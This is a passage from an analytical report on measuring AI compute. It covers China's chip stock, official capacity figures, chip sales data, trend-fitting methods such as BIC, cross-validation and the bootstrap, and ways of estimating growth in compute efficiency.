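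Dividing by 20% also seems to count some idle time twice. Corvino defines the 20% as the share of all the chips China has ever bought that are doing anything at a given moment, and the idle ones include training chips waiting between runs. But the 558,000 already includes chips waiting between runs, as well as spare capacity for answering users. The chips at work would be the 237,000 from the first step plus about 34,000 for training, averaged over the year, and dividing that sum by 0.2 gives only 1.4 million. Since the definition refers to chips China has bought, the natural comparison is with the 1.8 million in the country, not with a total that includes a million rented ones. The demand-side estimate makes it hard to believe that China has only a few hundred thousand H100e, or tens of millions, but it doesn't narrow the range in between by much. ChinaTalk itself later gave the two results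 as roughly 2.5 to 2.8 million.

The supply-side count relies on Epoch AI's data for legal imports and Huawei chips, which together make up nearly two-thirds of the compute inside China. When ChinaTalk and Epoch AI agree about China's total, that is partly because they use the same data.

### The official totals

Chinese officials report what they call intelligent computing capacity in EFLOPS, or 10¹⁸ operations per second. On 23 August 2025 Xiong Jijun, a vice minister of industry and information technology, gave a total of 788 EFLOPS for the end of June, according to Huanqiu's *2025中国算力大会* (2025). Xinhua's *China's intelligent computing capacity ranks second globally* (2025) reports that the head of the National Data Administration gave a figure of 780,000 PFLOPS, or 780 EFLOPS, five days later. In January 2026 another vice minister, Zhang Yunming, put the 2025 total at 1,590 EFLOPS. China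 Electronics News printed his answer in Chinese, and China Daily (2026) reported it in English.

Neither vice minister said which number format the figures referred to. This matters because an H100 is about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, so 1,590 EFLOPS would equal 1.6 million H100e at 16-bit but only 0.8 million at 8-bit. The National Data Administration's *Digital China Development Report* of June 2026 repeats the 1,590 figure and specifies 16-bit. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) labels the 788 EFLOPS figure 16-bit as well, and a later official figure supports that. Xinhua (2026) reported 2,185 EFLOPS at 16-bit for the end of June 2026, up 177% in a year, which implies 789 EFLOPS a year earlier.

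The official total for the end of 2025, 1.6 million H100e, is close to ChinaTalk's 1.8 million for compute inside China. Xiong gave the capacity figure alongside the number of server racks in use and the country's data storage, so it probably describes working facilities in China, while ChinaTalk also counts chips that buyers have not yet installed. It is unclear whether the government counts smuggled chips. ChinaTalk's figure without them is 1.4 million, so the official total falls between its two figures. This agreement is better evidence than the demand-side match, because the government presumably counted facilities rather than chip sales.

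The growth rates differ widely. Going from 788 to 1,590 EFLOPS in six months is growth of 4.1x per year, or a doubling time of about six months. The market research firm IDC expected much slower growth. In a February 2025 report with the server maker Inspur, which Gu covered, IDC put China at 725 EFLOPS for 2024 and forecast 1,037 for 2025, or 1.4x per year. IDC's forecast of 2,782 for 2028, which Tao cites, continues at 1.4x, a doubling time of about two years.

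The ministry's and IDC's figures started from nearly the same level. Digital China Summit (2025) gives the ministry's figure for the first quarter of 2025 as 748 EFLOPS, just above IDC's total for the previous year. So if the official count is right, IDC's forecast was too low. The ministry's later figures, including one in Xinhua Daily Telegraph's *China’s Intelligent Computing Power Capacity Reaches 1,882 EFLOPS* (2026), show how unusual the second half of 2025 was.

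| Date | Official total (EFLOPS) | In H100e, if 16-bit | Growth since the previous figure, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 748 | 0.76 million | |
| June 2025 | 788 | 0.80 million | 1.2x |
| December 2025 | 1,590 | 1.61 million | 4.1x |
| March 2026 | 1,882 | 1.90 million | 2.0x |
| June 2026 | 2,185 | 2.21 million | 1.8x |

The official increase of 800,000 H100e in six months seems high. Huawei's entire 2025 output of the 910C was worth about 460,000 H100e, and Epoch AI estimates that all the chips smuggled that year were worth 480,000. The official increase is nearly as large as these two sources combined for the whole year, and it is far from certain that the government counts smuggled chips. Companies may have switched on many chips in those months that they had bought earlier, and officials may have started to include data centres they had previously missed. The number of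 server racks in use rose by only 27% over the same six months. New AI racks hold far more computing power than ordinary ones, so this doesn't rule out real growth, but a wider count would produce much the same pattern.

I would not use 4x as China's growth rate, and 1.4x is a forecast that events have overtaken.

Year-on-year growth was 2.5x in March and 2.8x in June, but both periods include the jump. The jump may have come partly from a wider count, and the first annual comparison without it will run from December 2025 to December 2026. Growth in the first half of 2026 suggests an annual rate of about 1.9x. However, the Internet Info Agency (2026) quotes another official, the director of the National Institute of Data Development, as giving 2.4 million PFLOPS (2,400 EFLOPS) for the same date in June, which would raise the rate to 2.3x.

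### How missing data changes a trend

*Coverage* is the share of the real total that a dataset captures. If coverage stays constant, the dataset shows too little compute but the right growth rate, and on a logarithmic chart its line runs parallel to the true one. If coverage changes, the slope is wrong as well:

measured growth factor = true growth factor × (coverage at end / coverage at start)^(1/t)

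with t in years. Suppose that a country's stock doubles every year, from 100 units to 200 to 400, and that three analysts each see only part of it.

| Coverage over the three years | Measured stock | Measured growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15%, 15%, 15% | 15, 30, 60 | 2.0x per year | 12 months |
| 10%, 15%, 20% | 10, 30, 80 | 2.8x per year | 8 months |
| 20%, 15%, 10% | 20, 30, 40 | 1.4x per year | 24 months |

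All three measure the same stock in the middle year, and none contains an error about any data centre, but their doubling times differ by a factor of three.

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* compiles a dataset of about 500 systems from web searches, company announcements and existing lists, capturing an estimated 10 to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. Coverage is very uneven across companies, with about 43% of Meta's chips, 3% of ByteDance's and none of Apple's. The dataset includes at least a fifth of the H100s and H200s that Nvidia had made, but none of the roughly one million H20s. The researchers had traced 30,000 H20s to DeepSeek but left them out because they could not tell whether the chips were all at one site.

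To check their coverage of China, the researchers compared their totals with IDC's.

| Year | Dataset (EFLOPS, 16-bit) | IDC (EFLOPS, 16-bit) | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 10.5 | 75 | 14% |
| 2021 | 18.8 | 155 | 12% |
| 2022 | 34.6 | 260 | 13% |
| 2023 | 41.8 | 417 | 10% |
| 2024 | 146 | 725 | 20% |

From 2023 to 2024, Chinese compute grew 3.5x in the dataset and 1.7x in IDC's series. The dataset's coverage doubled that year, which accounts for the whole difference. Over all four years, the difference is much smaller, at 1.9x per year in the dataset and 1.8x in IDC's series, because the same change in coverage is spread over a longer period. Growth estimates from a long series are therefore more reliable than those from a short one, even when the individual data points are no better.

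The dataset also shows China's share of world capacity rising from about 20% in 2019 to 40% at the start of 2022, then falling to 15% by March 2025. The researchers are not sure that the rise was real, which makes it hard to attribute the fall to export controls. China stopped submitting machines to the Top500, the best-known ranking of supercomputers, in 2022, and its companies often announce a system without naming the chips or the number format.

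Missing speed figures for some number formats can also distort the gap between countries. The American systems in the dataset have 4.8 times the capacity of the Chinese ones when measured by 16-bit speed, but 7.7 times when measured in H100e. The conversion to H100e uses the fastest format on record for each system, so it counts a system with only a 16-bit figure at about half the capacity it would with an 8-bit figure. This probably affects Chinese systems more often.

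Changing sources partway through a series has the same effect as changing coverage. Dividing the Institute for Progress's 4.6 million H100e for 2026 by ChinaTalk's 2.8 million gives apparent growth of 1.6x, but some of that comes from different counting methods. Analysts can avoid this by calculating growth only within each source's own series.

They can also correct for coverage by dividing each year's total by the share they think they captured. For China, though, this just reproduces IDC's series, including any errors in it. The comparison between countries also depends on the coverage estimates, which the researchers put at 10 to 20% for both the United States and China. The United States has 75% of the compute in the dataset and China has 15%, which implies an American lead of five to one. The true lead would be ten to one if coverage were 10% for the United States and 20% for China,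 and two and a half to one if those percentages were reversed.

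## Fitting a growth rate and a doubling time

A growth rate can be wrong because the data's coverage changed or because an analyst fits the wrong line to good data. The analyst has to choose the period, which models or chips to include, and whether to let the growth rate change within that period. Each choice can change a doubling time by months.

### Fitting a straight line

The standard method is log-linear regression. The analyst takes the logarithm of each compute figure, C, and fits the straight line

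log C = a + b × t

where t is the time in years, a is the height of the line at the start and b is its slope. The usual rule, least squares, picks the a and b that make the sum of the squared vertical distances between the points and the line as small as possible. With base-10 logarithms, the growth factor is 10^b and the doubling time is 0.301 / b years. A slope of 0.5 therefore means growth of 3.2x per year, or a doubling time of about seven months.

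World chip sales are the first example. Epoch AI has published January 2026 estimates of the chips that each major designer sold per quarter. Total sales across these designers rose from 71,000 H100e in the second quarter of 2022 to 3.9 million in the third quarter of 2025. A regression on the 14 quarters gives b = 0.593, or growth of 3.9x per year and a doubling time of about six months.

The distances between the points and the line are the residuals. Because the scale is logarithmic, a point at twice the line's value is as far from the line as a point at half its value. If growth was steady, the points should fall above and below the line in no particular order. The table gives every second quarter.

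| Quarter | H100e sold | Value on the fitted line | Actual / fitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2022 | 74,000 | 85,000 | 0.87 |
| Q1 2023 | 117,000 | 167,000 | 0.70 |
| Q3 2023 | 394,000 | 331,000 | 1.19 |
| Q1 2024 | 925,000 | 656,000 | 1.41 |
| Q3 2024 | 1,361,000 | 1,297,000 | 1.05 |
| Q1 2025 | 2,718,000 | 2,567,000 | 1.06 |
| Q3 2025 | 3,892,000 | 5,080,000 | 0.77 |

Sales were well below the line in early 2023, well above it a year later and below it again by late 2025, which means they grew faster than the line at first and more slowly afterwards. Sales in the last quarter of 2023 were 5.9 times those of a year earlier, while a separate regression from the start of 2024 gives 2.7x per year. The single line's 3.9x per year is too low for 2023 and too high for the period since.

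Epoch AI's own fit, published in January 2026, gave growth of 3.3x per year, with a 90% interval of 2.7x to 4.1x. Both rates it gave in October, about 6x for 2023 and 2.5x since 2024, fall outside that interval. The researchers calculated the interval from the standard error of the slope, using a formula that assumes steady growth, so it covered uncertainty about the slope of one line but not the possibility that two lines would fit better.

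The slowdown was already visible in January's data, where the growth rate since 2024 was 2.7x. Growth may have slowed again since January, but Epoch AI found that the evidence was not statistically significant. The apparent further slowdown could also reflect a lull between chip generations, because Nvidia had not yet recorded any sales of its new Rubin chips in the quarter that ended in July.

The last point in a series can distort the fit if its data are incomplete. Epoch AI's January table also has figures for the fourth quarter of 2025, but the sales data end on 26 October for Nvidia and 2 November for Google. Including that quarter and the slightly incomplete first quarter of 2022 lowers the growth rate from 3.9x to 3.4x, almost entirely because of the 2025 quarter. The lower rate is close to the published 3.3x, so January's fit may have included the incomplete 2025 quarter. If so, the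 error happened to bring the published rate closer to the one Epoch AI adopted in October.

Other published rates differ because they describe other quantities. For example, Epoch AI has also estimated that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips grew 2.3x per year from 2019, but that figure is for an installed stock and covers several years before the surge.

### Deciding whether the line should bend

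Residuals often reveal a bend, but an analyst who looks hard enough can also find bends in random noise. Epoch AI therefore uses fixed rules to decide whether the trend in training compute has changed. It compares a straight line with two alternatives. A kinked line has two segments with different slopes that meet at a breakpoint. A line with a jump also changes slope, but its second segment can start at a different level. Epoch AI tests all the allowed break dates and keeps the one that fits best.

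A more flexible line nearly always fits the existing points better, so the comparison needs a penalty for flexibility. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) provides one. For a least-squares fit, leaving out a constant that is the same for every line, it is

BIC = n × ln(RSS / n) + k × ln n

where n is the number of data points, RSS is the sum of the squared residuals and k is the number of parameters the fit had to choose. Lower is better. With 49 data points, each extra parameter adds 3.9 to the BIC. A kinked line has two more parameters than a straight one, namely the second slope and the date of the break. It therefore gets a lower BIC only if it reduces the sum of the squared residuals by at least 15%.

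Cross-validation tests how well a line predicts data that wasn't used to fit it. In the ten-fold version, the analyst divides the data into ten groups, fits the line to nine of them and measures its errors on the tenth. The analyst repeats this until each group has been the test group, then averages the squared errors. A line that bends to follow noise tends to predict the test group badly, because the noise there is different.

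The two measures can give different results. In a 2024 study, Epoch AI fitted all three kinds of line to the largest language models released between June 2017 and May 2024.

| Line | BIC | Cross-validation error | Recent growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 151.2 | 0.51 | 10.0x per year | 3.6 months |
| Kinked, June 2020 | 136.3 | 0.42 | 5.0x per year | 5.2 months |
| Jump, June 2020 | 135.7 | 0.44 | 6.7x per year | 4.4 months |

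The straight line does clearly worse than the other two on both measures. Language models started small and grew very quickly until they caught up with the largest AI systems of other kinds, and a straight line extends that early growth rate into recent years. The other two lines are practically tied. The jump scores slightly better on BIC and the kink slightly better on cross-validation, but the jump gives a growth rate of 6.7x per year and the kink gives 5.0x. Epoch AI chose the kinked line, so it summarised language-model growth as 5x per year.

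Outliers can affect the estimated growth rate as much as the type of line does. Two game-playing systems from Google DeepMind, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, used an unusual amount of compute for their time, mostly to simulate games. Including them in the 2024 study's kinked fit for frontier models of all kinds lowers the estimate of recent growth from 4.2x to 3.3x per year, because they raise the line around the time of their release and it rises less steeply afterwards. Epoch AI leaves them out.

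The researchers estimate uncertainty with the bootstrap. From a list of 49 models, for example, the computer draws 49 at random with repeats allowed, so some models appear more than once and others not at all. It then repeats the fitting process on this sample, including the search for a breakpoint. After 1,000 rounds there are 1,000 growth rates, and the middle 90% form the 90% interval. For the kinked line in the table, the interval was 3.1x to 7.3x per year for the growth rate and April 2019 to December 2021 for the breakpoint.

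Because each round searches for the breakpoint again, the interval reflects uncertainty about when the trend changed, which the standard-error formula for a single line leaves out. The interval can also become extremely wide. Epoch AI fitted a kinked line to all notable models and required at least ten models on each side of the break, but the top of the 90% interval for recent growth was still 107,494x per year. In some samples the best break fell in late 2023, and the few months of models after it can produce almost any slope.

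A bootstrap interval can't account for changes in the growth rate after the data end. For example, Epoch AI's fit to frontier models released from 2010 to June 2020 gives growth of 6.9x per year, with a 90% interval of 5.9x to 8.0x. If training compute had kept growing at 6.9x per year after GPT-3, a frontier training run in December 2023 would have used about 2.6×10²⁶ FLOP, about five times as much as Gemini Ultra's.

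### Training compute in China and elsewhere

In January 2025 Epoch AI used these methods to compare the training compute of Chinese models with that of models from everywhere else. The researchers selected the models as follows:

1. They started with the 2,361 models in Epoch AI's database on 7 January 2025 and kept the 2,233 that had both a publication date and a compute estimate.
2. They counted a model as Chinese if at least one of its developers had its headquarters in China. This gave 485 Chinese models and 1,748 others.
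3. They removed the two AlphaGo systems, along with models that someone had fine-tuned from an existing model, since these would have counted the same training compute twice.
4. In each group they kept the *rolling top ten*, meaning every model that was among the ten largest in its group when it came out.
5. From these they kept language and multimodal models released since 2018, which left 49 from China and 60 from elsewhere.

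The order of the last two steps matters. Step 4 keeps only models that were large compared with AI models of every kind, and few language models were that large before 2020. Selecting the language models first would have included the small early ones, whose rapid catch-up growth produces the misleading 10x in the table above.

They used ten models rather than one because a list of only record-breaking models would be very short. The drawback is that the tenth-largest model may come from a developer far behind the frontier. The choice changes the growth rates only moderately.

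Following its rules, Epoch AI selected a straight line for the models from outside China, with growth of 4.8x per year (a doubling time of 5.3 months). For the Chinese models, it selected a kinked line with a breakpoint in October 2021 and growth of 2.9x per year after that (a doubling time of 7.8 months).

In both cases a tie-break decided the result. The rules normally select the line with the lowest BIC. If the BICs differ by less than 2, the rules select the line with the lowest cross-validation error, and if those errors are within 5% of each other, the line with the fewest parameters. BIC alone would have selected a line with a jump in April 2021 and then growth of 3.5x per year for China, and a line with a break in December 2019 and then growth of 4.3x per year for the other models. The researchers also calculated growth since late 2021 using only the largest model at each point.

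| Method | China | Elsewhere | Time for the gap to double |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's chosen lines | 2.9x per year | 4.8x per year | 17 months |
| Lowest BIC | 3.5x per year | 4.3x per year | 40 months |
| Largest model only | 3.1x per year | 4.2x per year | 27 months |

The last column comes from the ratio of the two growth factors. At annual growth factors of 2.9 and 4.8, the gap grows by a factor of 4.8 / 2.9, or 1.66, per year.

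All three methods give China a slower growth rate than everyone else. Even the highest Chinese rate, 3.5x, is lower than the lowest rate elsewhere, 4.2x. However, the methods give very different estimates of how fast the gap was widening. Over three years, the gap would grow to more than four times its size if it doubled every 17 months, but to less than twice its size if it doubled every 40 months. Treating 2.9x and 4.8x as precise figures hides this difference, which comes from the shape of the fitted lines rather than the quality of the data.

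The 4.8x figure is probably too high for recent years, because it comes from a single line through everything since 2018, whereas the Chinese 2.9x covers only the period after October 2021. If the non-Chinese line is allowed to bend in late 2019, growth afterwards is 4.3x, or 4.4x when the researchers lower the minimum number of models in a segment from ten to five, a threshold they describe as somewhat arbitrary. With only the largest models, growth since late 2021 is 4.2x. A fairer summary of the years before 2025 would be about 3x to 3.5x in China and 4.2x to 4.4x elsewhere.

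The fitted break in China's growth is poor evidence that American export controls caused the slowdown, because it falls in October 2021, a year before the first controls on the A100 and H100 in October 2022. The jump in the alternative fit came six months before the break. However, breakpoint dates are imprecise, and the 90% interval for the one in the 2024 study's table spans more than two and a half years, so the timing does not rule out an effect. Controls may also have kept growth slow after something else had slowed it.

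### Models without published compute

Only about 5% of the models in Epoch AI's database lacked a date or a compute estimate, but even a few gaps can matter a lot if they are for the largest models. OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had no compute figures. The researchers estimated compute for these and nine other important models by *imputation*, which here meant working back from each model's benchmark scores to the compute it probably took to achieve them.

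As with missing data centres, the main danger is a change in coverage. If developers stopped publishing compute figures just as their training runs became very large, smaller models would replace theirs in the top ten and the fitted line would flatten.

Imputation reduces this problem, but it may overestimate the compute used by a developer whose unusually good training methods achieve a high score with little compute. This hardly matters for the growth rates, since Epoch AI found that including the 11 estimates made no noticeable difference to its main results. But measurements of compute efficiency should exclude models with imputed compute, because estimating compute from a score already assumes how efficiently the compute was used.

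Epoch AI's comparison is nearly two years old and is hard to extend because developers keep compute figures secret. Epoch AI's later comparison of American and Chinese models by capability lists OpenAI's GPT-5.2, from December 2025, without a compute figure. The largest training run Epoch AI knows of is still Grok 4's, from July 2025. Other developers have probably passed it without publishing a number. If American companies publish less about their largest runs than Chinese ones do, a new fit to the published figures would make China appear to be catching up faster than it is.

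### Growth in chips made for China

Growth rates calculated from chip sales can be equally misleading, even though they don't depend on disclosures by model developers. Epoch AI's January 2026 table lists separately the Nvidia chips designed for China (the A800, H800 and H20) and Huawei's Ascend chips. Their combined total rose from about 16,600 H100e in the first quarter of 2023 to 65,800 in the first quarter of 2024, or 4.0x. Between the third quarter of 2023 and the third quarter of 2024, it rose from 65,700 to 86,100, or 1.3x. The first comparison gives a doubling time of six months, and the second gives about two and a half years.

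| Quarter | Nvidia, 2023 (H100e) | Nvidia, 2024 (H100e) | Huawei, 2024 (H100e) | Growth with Huawei | Growth without Huawei |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 | 16,600 | 20,800 | 45,000 | 4.0x | 1.25x |
| Q2 | 40,500 | 33,500 | 45,000 | 1.9x | 0.8x |
| Q3 | 65,700 | 41,100 | 45,000 | 1.3x | 0.6x |
| Q4 | 22,800 | 48,700 | 45,000 | 4.1x | 2.1x |
| Full year | 145,700 | 144,000 | 180,100 | 2.2x | 1.0x |

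Huawei has no column for 2023 because the data on its chips begin in 2024. It was already selling Ascend chips, but Epoch AI found less analyst coverage of earlier years and left them out. The first-quarter total rose by 49,200 H100e, of which about 45,000 came from Huawei's addition to the dataset. Without Huawei, growth was 1.25x. If, purely for illustration, Huawei had sold chips in early 2023 at half its 2024 rate, first-quarter growth would have been 1.7x.

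The rest of the variation comes from product launches and export rules. Nvidia had just started shipping the H800 in early 2023, so the first quarter is a low starting point. Sales then climbed until the United States banned the A800 and H800 in October. The fourth-quarter figure therefore covers only a few weeks of sales, which makes growth from then to the end of 2024 look high. The H20 did not ship until February 2024 and has much less computing power than the H800.

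Full-year totals smooth out most of this. In those totals, sales of Nvidia's China chips, measured in H100e, were almost exactly the same in 2023 and 2024. All of the apparent 2.2x growth comes from Huawei's entry into the data. A growth rate for both companies together would have to start in 2024.

From 2024 to 2025 the total rose from 324,000 to 608,000 H100e, or 1.9x, a doubling time of about 13 months. Huawei's sales grew 2.9x, while Nvidia's fell by almost half because the United States halted H20 exports in April 2025. A regression on the eight quarters gives only 1.6x, but the annual totals are a sounder basis for a growth rate because Huawei's eight quarterly figures come from two annual estimates. Epoch AI says it spreads annual estimates evenly over the quarters when it has nothing better. Huawei's figure in the table is therefore flat throughout 2024, almost triples on 1 January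 2025 and is flat again for the rest of the year.

Huawei's 2.9x growth figure is uncertain because it combines different sources. For 2024, Epoch AI used 400,000 of the older 910B chips, the lower end of what most analysts reported, and 50,000 of the newer 910C, a figure from the research firm SemiAnalysis. For 2025, it relied mainly on SemiAnalysis, which estimated far more 910Cs than other analysts did. Using SemiAnalysis's estimates for both years gives growth of about 2.8x at Epoch AI's conversion rates. Using estimates from the investment research firm Bernstein for both years gives about 2.5x, although Bernstein's 2024 figure covers only the 910B.

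Cambricon, another Chinese chip designer, is missing from the January table. Epoch AI has since estimated that Cambricon's sales of its main AI chip grew 4.4x, from about 25,000 in 2024 to 110,000 in 2025. But each chip provides only about a quarter of the compute of an H100, and adding Cambricon leaves the combined growth rate at 1.9x.

World sales have a similar break in coverage at the start of 2024, when Amazon and AMD enter the data along with Huawei. Epoch AI considered the effect on its 3.3x growth rate minimal because these companies made less than 10% of chips at that point. In its own table, however, they account for 25% of the computing power sold that quarter. More than half of that is Amazon's, and Epoch AI later greatly reduced its estimate of Amazon's chips. Counting only Nvidia and Google in every quarter lowers the 14-quarter growth rate from 3.9x to 3.6x.

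A comparison between China and the world should therefore start in 2024 and use complete quarters. In the first three quarters of 2025, sales of the Nvidia and Huawei chips made for China were 2.1 times their level in the same period of 2024, while world sales were 2.8 times their 2024 level. Adding Epoch AI's estimates of smuggled chips would narrow the difference a little, raising China's full-year growth from 1.9x to about 2.2x. China was still falling behind in the chips that reached the country, though these figures exclude rented compute.

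## Measuring the growth of compute efficiency

China's slower growth in chips would matter less if its compute efficiency were rising faster than its rivals'. Analysts measure efficiency growth as the yearly fall in the training compute needed to reach a fixed result, such as a given test score.

Suppose that reaching a certain score takes 8×10²⁴ FLOP today, 4×10²⁴ in eight months, 2×10²⁴ in sixteen months and 1×10²⁴ in two years. The compute required halves every eight months. Efficiency, which is the original requirement divided by the current one, rises from 1 to 2, 4 and 8, so it doubles every eight months. The halving time for required compute always equals the doubling time for efficiency. A year contains 12/8 = 1.5 of these periods, so each year efficiency is multiplied by 2^1.5 ≈ 2.83 and required compute falls by 65%. The percentages are easy to mix up because a 65% fall in required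 compute is the same change as a 183% rise in efficiency.

Analysts measure the growth of compute efficiency in four main ways. The best-known results describe models from 2023 or earlier and are now dated, but analysts still use the methods.

### Retraining to a fixed score

The most direct method is to train old and new designs to the same score and count the operations. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, did this for AlexNet, the image classifier that set off the modern wave of interest in neural networks in 2012. Their procedure was as follows:

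1. They trained AlexNet on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. For 79.1% of the test images, the correct label was among its five best guesses.
2. They trained later designs, mostly with published code and settings, and noted when each one matched that score.
3. For each design, they multiplied the operations per image by the number of images in the training set and by the number of passes through it.
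4. They kept the cheapest design at each date.

EfficientNet-b0, a 2019 design, matched AlexNet's accuracy with 44 times less training compute, because it needed 22 times fewer passes over the training data and half as many operations per pass. Hernandez and Brown estimate that compute efficiency doubled every 16 months, or grew 1.7x per year.

The measured efficiency gain depends on how long the old model trained. AlexNet reached 99.6% of its final score after 62 of its 90 passes through the training data. If its creators had stopped there, the gain would have been 30x rather than 44x, and the doubling time almost two months longer. The training settings for the newer models matter even more. When Hernandez and Brown changed how quickly the learning rate (the size of each adjustment during training) fell for these models, the measured efficiency often rose by a factor of two to four.

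Rates also vary by task. In machine translation, the compute needed to match a 2014 system fell 61-fold in three years, which means efficiency doubled about every six months. Retraining can't measure the gain when a capability first appears, because no older system exists to compare with. Hernandez and Brown thought their method underestimated progress for this reason.

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, is a current example of the same approach. Volunteers compete to train a small language model to a fixed target as fast as possible on standard hardware. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* (2026), 82 improvements since May 2024 had made training 33 times faster. That is a doubling time of about five months. The contest measures time rather than FLOP, so the figure includes better use of the chips as well as compute efficiency. The volunteers have also spent two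 years tuning for one small target, which commercial developers have no reason to do.

Retraining is impractical at the frontier because it would be too expensive to find out how much compute a model trained with 2012 methods would need to match GPT-4.

### Adding time to a scaling law

Analysts can avoid retraining models by estimating the trend statistically from published results. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) developed this method for image classifiers and found a doubling time of 9 months, with a 95% interval of 3.6 to 25.4 months. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) then applied it to text.

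The method starts from a scaling law, an equation that predicts a language model's loss from its size and its training data. Loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. Ho and colleagues added a time term:

L = E + (A / N^α) × e^(−μt) + (B / D^β) × e^(−νt)

Here L is the loss, N is the number of parameters (the values that training adjusts), D is the number of tokens in the training data and t is the publication date in years. E is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because text is never fully predictable. A, B, α and β describe how loss falls as models and datasets grow. The new constants, μ and ν, describe how much the loss falls each year as methods improve, with model size and the amount of training data held fixed.

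A model that improves in this way performs as if it had more parameters and more data. Its effective parameters double in a time T_N = (α/μ) × ln 2 and its effective data in T_D = (β/ν) × ln 2. Training compute is about 6 × N × D, so the two growth rates add up:

1/T_C = 1/T_N + 1/T_D

where T_C is the doubling time for compute efficiency. If effective parameters doubled every 24 months and effective data every 12, for example, efficiency would double every 8 months.

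Ho and colleagues collected data on more than 400 language models from about 200 papers. They used the 231 models, published between 2012 and 2023, that had the necessary figures and a score on one of three standard text datasets. They used cross-validation to choose among about 90 versions of the equation. Their preferred version leaves out E, which they could not estimate precisely from the data, and gives a doubling time of 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months.

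Expressed as annual growth, that interval runs from 1.8x to 6.3x, with a central estimate of 2.7x. After three years, efficiency would be about 6 times its starting level at the slow end and about 250 times at the fast end. Pooling the ten best versions of the equation gave a similar central estimate for the doubling time, 7.8 months, but a wider interval of 1.5 to 17.6 months.

Much of the uncertainty arises because developers adopted better methods and larger budgets at the same time, so the regression can't easily separate their effects on the loss. Nor can it separate better algorithms from better training data. The equation also assumes that an improvement saves the same proportion of compute for small and large models. Extended over 2014 to 2023, the estimated rate implies a total saving of about 22,000x, but Ho and colleagues point out that no pair of models in their data shows a saving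 even half that large.

### Inferring efficiency from a capability index

Benchmarks measure what a model can do, which matters more to users than how well it predicts encyclopedia text. But new models soon all score close to 100% on a benchmark, after which the benchmark no longer distinguishes them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) addresses this by estimating each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty together, on one scale. Two models that were tested on different benchmarks can then be compared through other models that were tested on both. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a scale of this kind.

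Analysts measure the growth of compute efficiency by comparing the estimated training compute of models that reached the same capability score at different dates. If one model reached a score of 130 with 2×10²⁵ FLOP and another reached it two years later with 2×10²⁴ FLOP, the required compute fell tenfold, so efficiency grew 3.2x per year. The *Rosetta Stone* estimates were higher than those from earlier methods, though broadly consistent with them.

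This method's weakness is that it requires knowing a model's compute, which leading developers rarely publish, but even an upper limit can help. In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the company's 2026 models used less than 1×10²⁶ FLOP, and many of them far less, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (2026). Grok 4, from July 2025, used about 5×10²⁶ FLOP. If at least one of those Claude models is as capable as Grok 4, which seems very likely, Anthropic matched it with at most a fifth of the compute within about 16 months, which implies a doubling time of at most seven months.

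But xAI may not have been an efficient developer in 2025. If the other company was already more efficient when Grok 4 came out, part of the fivefold saving reflects that gap rather than progress since then. A proper estimate would compare the models that needed the least compute to reach the score at each date, but outsiders don't know which models those were.

### Testing innovations one at a time

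Researchers can train small models with and without a particular innovation and measure how much compute it saves, instead of looking at finished models. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) used such experiments to look for the large gains that the scaling-law method implied. Their baseline was the LSTM, a design that reads text one token at a time. It was standard before the transformer, which nearly all current language models use.

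At small scale, they found very little of the 22,000x efficiency gain. To reach the loss that a transformer achieves with about 10¹⁵ FLOP, all the innovations they tested together reduced the compute needed by only 7.9x compared with an LSTM. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total reduction might be about 20x.

Gundlach and colleagues concluded that the saving depends on scale. For example, suppose an old design's loss falls in proportion to C^(−0.05), where C is compute, and a new design's loss falls in proportion to C^(−0.07). To match the new design at compute C, the old one needs compute proportional to C^(0.07/0.05), or C^1.4. The saving is therefore proportional to C^0.4 and grows 2.5x each time the new design's compute increases tenfold.

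That happens to be the difference between 7.9x and 20x. If the saving kept growing at this pace, it would reach about 13,000x at 10²³ FLOP, a little below GPT-3's scale. This extrapolation is very crude because it extends two figures across seven orders of magnitude, and the figures may not cover exactly the same innovations. But it shows how a 20x saving in a small experiment and a saving of many thousands of times at the frontier could both be right.

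Most of the progress also came from very few ideas. At 2023 levels of compute, the switch from LSTMs to transformers accounted for 72% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. (If the whole gain were 1,000x, that would mean about 145x from the transformer and 7x from everything else.) Most of the rest came from the discovery that developers had been building models too large for the amount of text used to train them. Ho and colleagues had credited the transformer with only 7.2x, with an interval of 3.3x to 46x. Their equation gave the transformer nearly the same value at 10²² FLOP as at 10²⁵, so it could not have captured a gain that grows strongly with scale.

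A doubling time for compute efficiency averages long periods of slow growth with a few jumps, so it is a poor guide to the next two or three years. Developers with smaller training runs also gain less efficiency from the same published idea, so applying one worldwide rate to both China and the West would overstate the gains of the side with less compute.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, ran a more recent experiment of this kind. They took one publicly known training recipe and one public dataset from each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained small models on different combinations, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. They compared the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, because loss is not comparable between models trained on different data. Better data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and better recipes by a factor of 3.7. The two gains were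 largely independent, so together they come to about 44x in six years, a doubling time of 13 months.

Patel and Han doubt that the split holds for large models. A small model has little capacity and benefits a lot from carefully filtered text, while a large one may do better with more text of lower quality. They also think better recipes were valuable mainly because they made very large training runs possible, a benefit that a test at 10¹⁹ FLOP doesn't measure.

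The table converts the published rates to the same units.

| Source | Period | What was measured | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | 2012–2019 | FLOP to match AlexNet | 16 months | 1.7x |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | to 2022 | Effective compute, image classifiers | 9 months | 2.5x |
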